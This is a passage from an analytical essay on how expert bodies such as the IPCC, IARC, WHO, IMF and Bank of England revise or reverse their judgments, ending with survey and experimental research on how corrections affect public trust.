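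The two months of denial also did harm, because Pachauri's insult and Lal's refusal turned a mistake by a few authors into a dispute about whether the IPCC would admit mistakes at all. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said he felt vindicated. He later announced an Indian institute for Himalayan glaciology and a national network to assess climate damage, and said India "cannot depend only on IPCC", according to Governance Now's *Pachauri a climate evangelist, says Jairam*. But Ramesh had been challenging the IPCC before it responded badly, so he might have done the same after a prompt erratum.

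Other events make it harder to tell how much trust the IPCC lost through its own conduct. Emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia were leaked in November 2009, and the Copenhagen climate summit disappointed many people that December. Polls in 2010 showed lower public confidence in climate science but could not separate these causes. A year later Pachauri was still in office and the controversy had faded, according to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate* (2011).

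### Sea level and the case for least drama

The IPCC could also underestimate. In 2007 it projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Satellites had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up, but the ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this, so the projection left out any future acceleration in ice flow. The IPCC disclosed the omission, said the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in line with temperature, and declined to give an upper limit. But the table listed 59 centimetres, and many readers took that as the worst case.

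In 2019 the IPCC estimated that sea levels would rise 84 centimetres by the end of the century if emissions stayed high, 10 centimetres more than its 2013 estimate, according to NL Times' *Rising sea levels could put Netherlands under 48 cm of water* (2019).

In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse, with Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer, argued that such underestimates are part of a pattern in which climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and scepticism and fear accusations of alarmism, so they demand more evidence for a frightening result than for a reassuring one. One of their main examples was sea level, which had been rising faster than the central projections of the IPCC's 2001 report.

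*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) gives some support to this view. It compares the IPCC's figures with those in individual studies and finds that many studies that assume high emissions project a rise of much more than a metre, above the IPCC's upper estimates. But not all of its explanations involve fear of drama. The models that the IPCC emphasised in 2013 may respond too weakly to warming ice sheets, and the IPCC may report a narrower part of the probability distribution than other researchers do. The paper also suggests that leaving the work entirely to natural scientists makes the results more conservative.

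The history of the projections does not fit a steady bias towards caution. The table gives the top of the IPCC's main end-of-century range in each report. The emissions scenarios, baselines and probabilities changed between reports, so only the broad movement is informative.

| Report | Top of the main range |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 110 cm |
| 1995 | 95 cm |
| 2001 | 88 cm |
| 2007 | 59 cm, without faster ice flow |
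| 2013 | 98 cm |
| 2019 | 110 cm |
| 2021 | 101 cm |

The figure fell three times before it rose, and by 2019 it was back at its 1990 level. Nordhaus's test of forecasts checks whether revisions keep going in the same direction, and a body that was always too cautious at first would keep raising its figure. The fall to 59 centimetres looks more like a decision about what to leave out.

A high estimate can also turn out to be wrong. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard calculated that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. With an improved model, they and their colleagues later cut their central estimate by more than half. If the IPCC had adopted the 2016 figure, it would have had to make the same cut.

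The thesis also has trouble with the 2007 impacts volume, which erred towards more drama. PBL found that the top-level summary singled out negative effects of climate change, an approach that governments had endorsed. The InterAcademy Council found that some statements rated "high confidence" had little evidence behind them. Authors in different working groups of the same assessment were therefore cautious in one place and careless in another, and scientists' general temperament cannot explain both.

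The penalties for the two mistakes were nevertheless very unequal. The exaggerated claim about glaciers led to an international inquiry, while the low sea-level range led to criticism in journals and a higher number in the next edition. An author who noticed this would have good reason to prefer a low estimate, like the panel protecting its reputation in the varnish example.

Dutch planners acted before the IPCC revised its projections of sea-level rise. By 2008, Dutch official bodies had published high-end estimates of 130 and 150 centimetres by 2100. According to PBL, the government matched its assumptions to how long each decision would last. It assumed the current rate of 20 centimetres a century for coastal measures with a lead time of five years, 60 for those with a lead time of 50 to 100 years, and 85 for land set aside for the next 100 to 200 years. In 2021 the IPCC moved closer to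 this approach. It kept its main range but added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, while stating that it had low confidence in the processes involved.

### Cancer classifications that moved

IARC names the evidence behind each classification, so readers can more easily see why one changed. In the table, the years for talc and acrylonitrile are when the experts met, and the others are publication years.

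| Agent | Earlier group | Later group | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | 2B (1987) | 3 (1999) | 12 years |
| Coffee | 2B, for bladder cancer (1991) | 3 (2016) | 25 years |
| Talc without asbestos, inhaled | 3 (2006) | 2A (2024) | 18 years |
| Talc-based body powder, genital use | 2B (2006) | 2A (2024) | 18 years |
| Acrylonitrile, used in plastics | 2B (1998) | 1 (2024) | 26 years |

IARC moved saccharin to Group 3 in 1999 because researchers had worked out how it causes cancer in rats. High doses form a calcium phosphate deposit in rat urine, which damages the lining of the bladder, and the cells that grow back to repair it sometimes become tumours. The deposit does not form in human urine, which has a different composition. IARC's rules let experts place an agent in Group 3 when there is strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in people. IARC still accepted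 the rat findings it had relied on in 1987, but no longer treated them as evidence about humans.

Soon afterwards, in 2000, the US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens. That year Congress also repealed the warning label it had required on products containing saccharin since 1977, which manufacturers had spent years trying to have removed. Canada, which had banned saccharin in most foods in the 1970s, did not allow it again until 2014. Regulators in both countries had access to the same studies as IARC, so the sequence does not prove that they were acting because of IARC's decision.

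**Coffee**'s classification changed because of better studies of people. In the research behind the 1991 judgment, patients with bladder cancer tended to drink more coffee than healthy people. But smokers also tend to drink more coffee, and smoking causes bladder cancer. Suppose 3% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop the disease, and coffee has no effect. If 600 of 1,000 smokers drink coffee but only 300 of 1,000 non-smokers do, there will be 21 cases among the 900 coffee drinkers (2.3%) and 19 among the 1,100 others (1.7%), so the cancer rate will be about a third higher among coffee drinkers.

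By 2016 IARC's experts had more than 1,000 studies to review, and the larger and better-controlled ones showed no consistent link between coffee and bladder cancer. The experts also found signs that coffee drinkers had a lower risk of cancers of the liver and the lining of the womb. At the same meeting they placed very hot drinks, above 65°C, in Group 2A, based on evidence about cancer of the oesophagus. In 2018 a California court ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms during roasting. The state exempted coffee from such warnings in 2019, relying partly on IARC's review.

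Group 3 does not mean that an agent is safe. IARC once had a Group 4 for agents that probably do not cause cancer, but it placed only one chemical there and abolished the category in 2019. Its experts can still withdraw a suspicion by moving an agent to Group 3, but they can no longer formally classify it as unlikely to cause cancer.

**Talc** moved in the opposite direction, to Group 2A. IARC's new evaluation replaced two earlier ones, for inhaled talc and for body powder used on the genitals, according to AIHA's *IARC* (2025), a news item from an American association of workplace health specialists. Talc that contains asbestos stays in Group 1. The evidence in humans, mainly on ovarian cancer, was only "limited", because women with cancer may remember their use of powder differently and asbestos may have contaminated some products. The experts combined it with "sufficient" evidence in animals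 and strong mechanistic evidence, some of it from human cells, to reach the new classification.

Much of the animal evidence came from a rat study that the US government published in 1993. The 2006 group had also considered that study but rated it lower. Part of the change therefore came from reinterpreting existing data, which a search for recent studies would not reveal.

Johnson & Johnson stopped selling talc baby powder before IARC acted, in North America in 2020 and worldwide in 2023. The company faced tens of thousands of lawsuits over the powder but maintained that it was safe. In September 2024, two months after IARC announced its result, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency recommended classifying talc as a presumed human carcinogen. The Dutch authorities had proposed a classification before IARC's experts met. IARC published its full reasoning only in September 2025, about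 15 months after the meeting, instead of the usual nine.

### Glyphosate and aspartame

IARC's experts evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate for the first time in March 2015 and placed it in Group 2A. They rated the evidence of cancer in humans as limited, with a possible link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and found sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. In May 2016 the WHO and the UN's food agency's joint expert meeting on pesticide residues concluded that glyphosate in the diet was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people. The European Chemicals Agency and the US Environmental Protection Agency also declined to call it a carcinogen.

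The distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of this disagreement. It applies to the WHO's pesticide meeting, which judged the risk from food, but not to the European agencies, which judged hazard, as IARC did. The European agencies considered unpublished studies submitted by manufacturers, while IARC uses evidence that the public can examine. IARC's experts also gave weight to studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other chemicals, and the agencies disagreed with IARC about how to analyse tumours in mice and rats.

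A 2017 study of more than 54,000 American pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. IARC kept glyphosate in Group 2A, and its advisers saw no reason in 2024 to reopen the classification. This follows from IARC's rules, under which two of the three kinds of evidence (human, animal and mechanistic) are enough for Group 2A. Even without the human studies, the animal and mechanistic evidence could keep glyphosate there. To move it down, experts would have to judge the animal or mechanistic evidence differently.

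Regulators mostly did not follow IARC. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for five years in 2017 and for ten in 2023. But from 2018 onwards, American juries awarded large sums to users with lymphoma, whose lawyers relied on IARC's classification. In 2020 the manufacturer, Bayer, agreed to pay up to about $10 billion to settle most of the claims.

IARC and the WHO's food-additive committee announced their results on the sweetener aspartame together on 14 July 2023. IARC placed it in Group 2B on limited evidence about liver cancer, while the committee left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2,800 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams, so that person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no other source. People could read about the hazard and the dose in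 the same announcement, whereas with glyphosate they had to wait 14 months for the WHO's pesticide experts to report on the dose.

Despite the coordination, the US Food and Drug Administration said it disagreed with IARC's reading of the studies, and beverage companies stressed the committee's finding that existing limits were safe. Reuters had reported the planned classification early, so the public heard about the hazard two weeks before it heard what dose was considered safe. But no regulator had to choose between two parts of the WHO, and the dispute soon died down.

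### What can be learned about cause

The joint announcement may not be why the reaction to aspartame was calmer than the reaction to glyphosate. Glyphosate was in a higher category, had a single dominant manufacturer that potential victims could sue, and was already the subject of a long campaign against genetically modified crops. Aspartame might have caused little trouble even if IARC had announced its verdict alone. With only two cases and several differences between them, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

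Documents can settle narrower questions. The mistaken figure for the Pindari glacier is strong evidence of where the IPCC's text came from, and the reviewers' comments prove that the authors were warned. Good records of dates can sometimes also rule out a cause. Schiermeier wrote that the Dutch sea-level figure sparked PBL's investigation. PBL's report dates the discovery of that error to January in one passage and February in another. If February is correct, the discovery cannot have prompted the resolution that parliament passed on 28 January.

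Famous cases are also a poor sample of published errors. The IPCC's list of errata for the 2007 impacts volume has 49 entries, including wrong dates, wrong references and a figure of 1.5 million that should have been 1.6 million. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed most of them, and nearly all were corrected without a crisis. Someone who studied only the glacier paragraph might wrongly conclude that published errors lead to crises.

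## Case histories: pandemic guidance and financial warnings

In spring 2020 the WHO had to issue advice on a virus that scientists had known about for only a few months, and it sometimes changed that advice within days. In four cases the dates and evidence are clear enough for an outsider to judge whether the first advice was reasonable, whether the WHO stated how unsure it was, and whether it explained the change.

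### Masks

The WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19*, dated 6 April 2020, reported no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community from infection and said medical masks should be kept for health workers. Masks were so scarce that in March the WHO had asked manufacturers to raise production of protective equipment by 40%. Advising the public to wear masks could therefore have done harm if people had bought the ones that nurses needed. The WHO said it would revise the advice as more data became available.

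Sixty days later, on 5 June, the WHO advised governments to encourage the public to wear masks where the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep their distance. It advised people over 60 or with underlying conditions to wear medical masks in areas of community transmission. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, attributed the change to "evolving evidence", according to Medical Xpress' *Wear masks in public, says WHO in new coronavirus advice* (2020).

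The evidence had changed less than the advice. Four days earlier, *The Lancet* had published a WHO-commissioned review that found far fewer infections among people who wore masks. But the studies were observational, most came from hospitals, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The WHO still wrote in June that it had no high-quality direct evidence on masks for healthy people in the community. New Zealand's health ministry welcomed the advice but, the *NZ Herald* reported, saw "no convincing evidence one way or other" to require such masks.

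So most of the change came from a different view of how to act on weak evidence. In April the WHO treated the lack of proof as a reason not to recommend masks. By June masks were easier to get, cloth masks cost very little, and officials knew more about people who spread the virus before they felt ill. In the terms of the solvent example, the panel had lowered its threshold for warning without becoming much surer of harm.

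The WHO's first judgment on masks was defensible as a way to share out scarce supplies, but much weaker as a statement about whether masks work, because few researchers had tested them outside hospitals. The WHO did state that its advice was provisional, but it only partly explained the change. The June edition of *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) opens with a list of the main differences from April, such as updated information on transmission, but the list does not explain why the WHO now weighed weak evidence differently. Later trials did not settle the matter. In Bangladesh in 2021, researchers who promoted masks in hundreds of villages cut symptomatic infections by about a tenth.

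### Hydroxychloroquine

The malaria drug hydroxychloroquine was one of several treatments in Solidarity, the WHO's international trial in hospital patients. On Friday 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published an observational study of about 96,000 patients in which those who took the drug died at a higher rate. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Organization Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of Multinational COVID-19 Treatments Trial* reported that the trial's executive group decided the next day to pause the drug's arm of the trial, and that Tedros announced the pause on Monday 25 May.

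The data came from Surgisphere, a small company, and within a week more than 100 scientists had signed a letter questioning the data. On 3 June the WHO resumed the trial after its data monitoring experts reviewed the evidence and gave what The Pharmaceutical Journal's *World Health Organization resumes hydroxychloroquine arm of COVID-19 SOLIDARITY trial* reported as an "all-clear". Three of the study's authors retracted it on 4 June.

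On 5 June researchers running Recovery, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. About 26% of the patients who took it had died within 28 days, against about 24% of those who did not, a difference that chance could explain. On 17 June the WHO stopped giving the drug to new patients in its Solidarity trial. According to the WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020), Solidarity's leaders based this decision on the trial's data, Recovery's results and a Cochrane review of other studies. The WHO confirmed the decision on 4 July after an interim analysis. Its press release gave few details, according to i-Base's *Hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir/r arms stopped in the WHO SOLIDARITY study* (2020).

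The WHO reached only one verdict on whether the drug worked and did not change it, although to a newspaper reader this looked like four changes of mind in six weeks. A question-and-answer document on the pause, posted by NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, stated that the executive group was not judging whether there was evidence of harm, and that a review would follow by mid-June. The group therefore stated its uncertainty well and gave a date for resolving it.

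It is harder to say whether the pause was reasonable. Patients in a trial deserve protection from a drug that may be killing them, and the pause stopped recruitment for only 11 days. But the trial already had better evidence than the paper, because its patients had been randomly assigned to get the drug or not. The Recovery team asked its own monitoring committee to review its data and kept recruiting. If the WHO had done the same over that weekend, it might have avoided two of its four announcements. The WHO acted on a striking new study before anyone had checked it, when it could have responded by checking the study.

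### Remdesivir

On 20 November 2020, the panel for the WHO's living guideline made a conditional recommendation against giving the antiviral remdesivir to hospital patients, however ill they were. Its evidence came from four trials with just over 7,000 patients. In Solidarity, the largest, 11.0% of patients given remdesivir died, compared with 11.2% of the others. The panel said that a benefit was still possible but had not been shown. American regulators had approved remdesivir a month earlier, mainly because patients given it in another trial had recovered faster.

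In April 2022 the panel recommended remdesivir, again conditionally, for people who were not severely ill but were at high risk of going to hospital. It now had evidence that the drug helps when patients take it early, which nobody had established in 2020. In a trial of 562 such patients, 0.7% of those on remdesivir went to hospital or died, compared with 5.3% on placebo.

In September 2022 the panel also changed its advice on hospital patients, suggesting remdesivir for severe illness and advising against it for critical illness. Solidarity's final results covered 8,275 patients. Of those given the drug, 14.5% died, compared with 15.6% of those not given it, a difference still compatible with chance. Among patients who needed oxygen but not a ventilator, however, 14.6% died with remdesivir and 16.3% without, and the confidence interval just excluded no effect. For patients already on ventilators,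 the estimate was of higher mortality with remdesivir.

Only the advice on severe illness was reversed, and that took 22 months. The panel had prepared for the change in 2020 by supporting further trials, especially to find out which groups of patients might benefit. Unlike the early advice on cooling after cardiac arrest, this recommendation does not seem to have delayed research. The panel had also published a low certainty rating, so doctors could see from the start that the advice might change.

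The case for the September change is not overwhelming, because researchers who divide patients into enough groups will find one that seems to benefit by chance. But the pattern had a plausible explanation, since an antiviral should work better before the disease has done most of its damage, and the panel kept the recommendation conditional.

### Airborne spread

On 28 March 2020 the WHO posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on social media. It added that the virus spread mainly through droplets, which fall to the ground instead of hanging in the air. Its technical documents were more cautious. *Advice on the use of masks in the community* (2020), dated 19 March, said that current information suggested transmission through droplets or contact. By 6 April the WHO was calling these the "two main routes", which left open the possibility of others.

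The wording then moved in small steps:

- On 9 July 2020, three days after the publication of an open letter from 239 scientists, the WHO wrote that it could not rule out transmission through smaller particles, called aerosols, in crowded and badly ventilated rooms.
- In October 2020 it accepted that this could happen in specific settings.
- In its guidance of 1 December 2020, WHO's *Mask use in the context of COVID-19* (2020), it still advised health workers to wear ordinary medical masks with COVID-19 patients, and close-fitting respirators during procedures that generate aerosols.
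- On 30 April 2021 it told the public that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols as well as droplets.
- In December 2021 it used the word "airborne" for ordinary transmission on its public information page.

The March statement was unreasonable because the WHO presented a lack of reports of airborne spread as proof that there was none. Its infection-control experts reserved the word "airborne" for diseases such as measles and demanded strong evidence before adding to the list, partly because hospitals would then need respirators they did not have. That threshold may be sensible for a hospital rule, but it is a bad one for telling families whether to open a window, which takes almost no effort or money.

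The WHO also never issued anything like an erratum for the March post. Each new page replaced an older one, so readers had to compare them to notice that the advice had reversed over 21 months. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. The WHO resisted accumulating evidence from outbreaks and experiments, none of it conclusive alone, although it acted within a day on one bad paper about hydroxychloroquine.

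### The IMF before 2008

The International Monetary Fund had many chances to revise its judgment, since it published eight editions of the Global Financial Stability Report between 2004 and 2007. The April 2006 edition said that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing the risk of bad loans on to other investors. The April 2007 edition, published when American mortgage lenders were already failing, judged that trouble in subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with poor credit records, was unlikely to threaten the whole financial system. The World Economic Outlook, the IMF's main economic forecast, saw less risk to the world economy that month than it had six months before.

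Credit markets seized up in August 2007. By April 2008 the IMF had estimated potential losses of about $945 billion. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the board and not to management, published its account of this failure in 2011. It found that the IMF had given few clear warnings and that the main message of the IMF's reports was continued optimism. The financial stability reports did mention some of the weaknesses, but only in general terms and surrounded by reassurance. The IMF had even recommended the American and British approach to financial regulation to other countries.

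The evaluators gave several reasons why staff did not change their view. Most IMF economists believed that a crisis in a large rich country was very unlikely, and they gave little weight to evidence against it. Those who studied economies and those who studied banks worked in separate departments and seldom combined what they knew. Staff also told the evaluators that disagreeing with the prevailing view could harm a career, and some felt unable to criticise the IMF's largest shareholders. Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, publicly warned in 2005 that new financial products were making the system riskier, but the evaluators found that this had little effect on the main reports.

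Evaluators writing after a crash know which warnings to look for. IMF staff had also warned repeatedly that the large US trade deficit would end in a sudden fall of the dollar, and nobody could have been sure in 2006 which danger deserved more space. Even so, the evidence on incentives and on separate departments does not depend on hindsight. It also shows the limit of publishing often, since authors who published every six months kept confirming the same view because the schedule did not require anyone to argue against the previous report.

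### The buffer release of March 2020

When the pandemic began, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee already had a revision prepared. In a crisis, it can lower the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks must build up in normal times, so that banks can absorb losses without cutting back their lending.

In December 2019 the committee had decided to raise the buffer in December 2020 from 1% to 2% of banks' risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. On 11 March 2020, the day the WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic, the committee cut the rate to zero with immediate effect. It expected to keep the rate there for at least a year and estimated that the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses.

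This was as complete a reversal as the WHO's on masks, and it came within three months. Hardly anyone called it a U-turn, because people knew the committee had built the buffer in order to release it. The committee did not have to say its December decision had been a mistake, and it announced how long the new setting would last so that banks could plan.

The Bank has since credited the buffer with helping banks keep lending through recent shocks. That is plausible but hard to prove for 2020, when the government was also guaranteeing many business loans and the Bank was cutting interest rates.

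### The European warning of September 2022

The ESRB issued its first general warning about the European Union's financial system on 22 September 2022 and published it a week later. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, and interest rates were rising quickly. The board judged that severe outcomes had become more likely since the start of the year. It feared that firms and households would struggle to repay their debts, that banks would lose money on loans, and that asset prices would fall sharply and force investors to hand over cash as security for their borrowing.

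The last of these happened in Britain, outside the board's territory, before the warning was published. British pension funds had borrowed against government bonds, whose prices plunged after a budget announcement on 23 September. The funds had to sell more bonds to raise cash quickly, and on 28 September the Bank of England began buying bonds. The ESRB had identified the right mechanism, but the European Union had no general financial crisis in the following year, even though the large Swiss bank Credit Suisse had to be rescued in March 2023. Nobody can tell how much the warning helped, because energy prices also fell.

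### One judgment across five editions

The Bank of England's view of AI companies allows a closer look at how a financial body revises, because the committee has returned to the subject at short intervals and kept its wording comparable. Its main statements, in its own words where quotation marks appear, were these:

| Date | Share prices | AI companies' borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | "again appear stretched in a historical context" | Not in the summary |
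| October 2025 | "appear stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on Artificial Intelligence" | Not discussed |
| December 2025 | "materially stretched", again particularly for AI companies | "increasing quickly" |
| July 2026 | "more stretched" on some measures | "has accelerated rapidly" |
| November 2026 | Still too high on some measures, despite recent falls | "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" |

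In July 2025 the Bank of England was mainly concerned with American tariffs, and its summary did not connect high share prices with AI. The Bank made that connection in a short interim document, its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025). The committee also changed its description of the risk of a sharp fall, from "remains high" in July to "has increased". As evidence, it noted that on one measure comparing prices with past earnings, American shares were almost as expensive as at the peak of the dot-com bubble in 2000, and that five companies made up close to 30% of the main American index.

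By December 2025 the Bank of England was also considering the risks from debt. It cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as loans. If share prices fell, lenders could now lose money too. In July 2026 the Bank reported that analysts expected the largest AI-focused technology companies to invest over $1 trillion in 2028, up from less than $600 billion in forecasts from December.

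In July the committee added a staff calculation of the effects of a 45% fall in American share prices over six quarters, with a sharp rise in companies' borrowing costs. Staff estimated that this would lower British output by 2.2% and judged that British banks could withstand it. The committee has not published a probability of a crash, so nobody can say whether "materially stretched" in December meant a 10% or a 40% chance of one within a year.

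Investors' expectations for AI companies swung repeatedly in the autumn. On 1 October, *Not everybody always wins* (Dina, 2026) reported that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, was warning of market shocks from AI. In the week before the Bank's next report, companies on the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value and then recovered part of it, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

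The committee remained concerned after prices fell. The Bank of England wrote in its report of 26 November that weaknesses it had already identified had amplified some market moves, but that spillovers between markets had been limited. *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site now Finance, reported that share valuations still looked too high on some measures and depended heavily on the profits that investors expected from AI. The committee was now most concerned about how the companies, their suppliers and their lenders were financing each other. Morningstar reported the Bank's estimate that the largest technology companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion.

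Each edition since July 2025 has expressed more concern than the one before, a pattern Nordhaus took as a sign that forecasters were reacting too slowly. Here, though, borrowing was growing, so even a committee that judged it correctly each time would have grown more concerned. A better criticism is that the committee might have expected analysts' investment forecasts to rise again, since they had risen repeatedly.

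The committee did not tighten its rules for banks after strengthening its warning. It left the countercyclical buffer at 2% in October, in December and the following July. In December, on the same day it wrote that risks had increased, it lowered its benchmark for bank capital from about 14% to about 13% of risk-weighted assets. It explained that the buffer covers banks' lending within Britain, where households and firms had fairly low debts, and that the benchmark reflects long-term changes in the banks. But the two announcements together are easy to misread as a sign that the committee did not believe its own warning.

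The Chancellor discussed the December report with Bailey on 26 February 2026, 12 weeks after its publication. In October, HM Treasury used its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) to thank the committee for its work on AI, agree that it had "rightly noted" the risks from geopolitics, and ask it to deliver its changes to capital rules as quickly as possible.

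### Blame for changing and blame for silence

People mostly blame health bodies for changing their advice and financial bodies for failing to warn. A mask recommendation applies to millions of people, and they notice when it changes. Few people read a warning about company debt, and those who do can ignore it without immediate consequences. If no crisis follows, they forget it. After a crash, journalists and parliaments go back to the earlier reports to see what they failed to warn about, as the IMF's evaluators did.

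The airborne case is an exception, because the WHO's critics objected mainly that it changed its guidance too slowly. This suggests that the public more readily forgives a health body for revising quickly than for defending an error, but one case cannot establish that.

A health panel that fears being called inconsistent may wait for more evidence than the decision requires, while a financial committee has reason to mention every danger in every edition, since nobody will blame it for a warning that doesn't come true. Suppose a crisis comes in one year out of 20. If the committee warns every year, nobody can accuse it of silence, but a reader who sees its warning still puts the chance of a crisis that year at 5%. If it warns in only four of those years, including the crisis year, a reader who sees the warning can put the chance at 25%. The Bank of England has called share prices stretched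 in every edition since July 2025, so a reader learns more from changes in its wording than from the presence of the warning.

### Can a warning cause the crisis?

A public warning can cause a sound bank to fail. Suppose a bank has £10 in cash, £95 in loans and £100 of deposits, which is enough to repay everybody eventually. If it has to sell loans quickly, it gets only 80p for each pound. When customers withdraw £30, the bank pays out its cash and sells £25 of loans for £20. It then has £70 of loans to cover the remaining £70 of deposits, so it survives. If customers withdraw more than £30, the bank can't fully repay those who stay, so every customer has a reason to withdraw before the others. A warning that raised withdrawals from £25 to £35 would therefore make this bank fail.

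On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next day customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The bank had already been unable to raise money in the markets for weeks, but the news turned its funding shortage into a run.

A general statement that shares are expensive is much less dangerous, because it names no institution and gives investors few facts they could not find themselves. Investors kept buying after the committee's warning of October 2025. By late June 2026 the main American and British indices were about 10% higher than in December, and an index of semiconductor companies had risen 97% since the start of the year. The November falls came before the November report, so that report cannot have caused them. The earlier warnings could have contributed a little, but investors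 had more obvious reasons to change their minds about AI profits.

Borrowed money makes such statements riskier. An investor who has bought shares with a loan may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. In July 2026 the Bank reported that hedge funds' balances with the brokers that finance their share trading had grown by around 40% in a year. A warning that started a modest sell-off in 2025 could start a larger one now. An assessor who delays a warning for fear of upsetting the market may therefore find it more dangerous to issue with every edition. This is a reason to publish early, in mild words, and to strengthen them in small steps, as the Bank has done.

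For health bodies, as for financial ones, a successful precaution can look like a false alarm. If the WHO's advice in April 2020 did keep masks in hospitals, it reduced the shortage the WHO feared, and critics could then argue that the WHO need not have worried.

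## Surveys and experiments on corrections, reversals and trust

The case histories don't show how much trust a body loses by changing a judgment, because other things happened at the same time. Surveys can measure how far trust fell, and experimenters can give different people different versions of the same event and compare their reactions. Nearly all of this research is about the public. Officials and ministers, the main readers of standing assessments, took part in only a few experiments, and none of these seems to test how they react when a body reverses itself.

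### The public after the climate controversies

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) reports surveys of 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and 1,001 between 24 December 2009 and 4 January 2010, a few weeks after the leak of climate scientists' emails. The share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell from 83% to 74%.

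The leak can explain only part of that fall. About a quarter of Americans had followed the story, and 53% of those, or about 13% of all adults, said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. Among those who had followed it, 80% of conservatives reported less trust, compared with 9% of liberals. Over the same period, unemployment rose from 6.6% to 10%, and newspapers ran far fewer stories about climate change. By May 2011, 76% of Americans trusted scientists on the subject.

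This survey ended before *The Sunday Times* ran the Himalayan glacier story in mid-January 2010, although it is often taken as evidence of how the IPCC's mistakes hurt the panel. Jon Krosnick, a political scientist at Stanford University, asked about the glaciers in June 2010. About 13% of his respondents knew of the reports and thought they showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and 9% said the same about the emails. He found that 71% trusted environmental scientists at least moderately, slightly more than in 2008. Big Think quotes him as saying scientists were "overreacting to these events".

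The two teams asked different questions at different times, so both may be right. Trust could have dipped in the winter and recovered by the summer. Leiserowitz and colleagues also mention two polls, taken two weeks apart in late 2009, that showed an 11% drop in trust in what scientists say about the environment.

Climategate may have mattered more among people who pass information on. In *The legacy of climategate* (2012), Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues reported that it had shaken a small minority of the American public and a somewhat larger minority of television news professionals, mostly conservatives. It also pushed climate scientists to explain their work more actively. In *Learning the lessons of Climategate* (2020), Raman and Pearce concluded that climate change had fared in a more mixed way as a public issue than people had predicted in 2009, when some feared irreparable damage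 to the case for action.

### The public after changing pandemic advice

In August 2021 the Pew Research Center asked more than 10,000 American adults about changes in public health advice during the pandemic. About six in ten said the changes made sense because scientific knowledge is always being updated. About half said the changes had made them less confident in the recommendations, so some people must have held both views.

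*An anchor in troubled times* analyses German surveys in which the share of people who trusted science and research rose from 46% in September 2019 to 73% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, then fell to 60% by November. By that time German authorities had reversed their advice on masks, and trust was still well above its 2019 level. But people may rally behind scientists in an emergency, and the surveys cannot show whether trust would have fallen less without the reversal.

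For *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers asked internet users in South Africa how their trust in science had changed. Fewer than half of the answers directly addressed the pandemic's effect. Most of the people who gave those answers reported either a decline or little change, and those who already trusted science least were the most likely to report a decline. People's memories of their past trust are unreliable, and someone who distrusts science now may well overestimate how much they used to trust it.

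### Experiments on changed advice

Researchers can isolate the effect of a change by varying how they describe what came before it. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) had 300 Canadians and Americans read four short passages about COVID-19. For example, one group read that officials had advised people to wear masks months ago and still did, while the other read that officials had advised against masks and now recommended them. On a seven-point scale, the second group rated public health authorities about half a point lower for expertise and about 0.3 points lower for trustworthiness, though the difference in trustworthiness was just short of statistical significance.

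Canadians who read about changes were also less keen to download a contact tracing app, scoring 2.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2. Americans showed no such difference.

In a second study with 1,399 Americans, some participants first read a 98-word message explaining that science is a process of discovery, so advice based on the best evidence will change. The message also asked them to imagine being a public health authority.

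| Average rating of public health authorities, out of 7 | Advice described as consistent | Advice described as changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, no forewarning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness, with forewarning | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Expertise, no forewarning | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Expertise, with forewarning | 5.01 | 5.09 |

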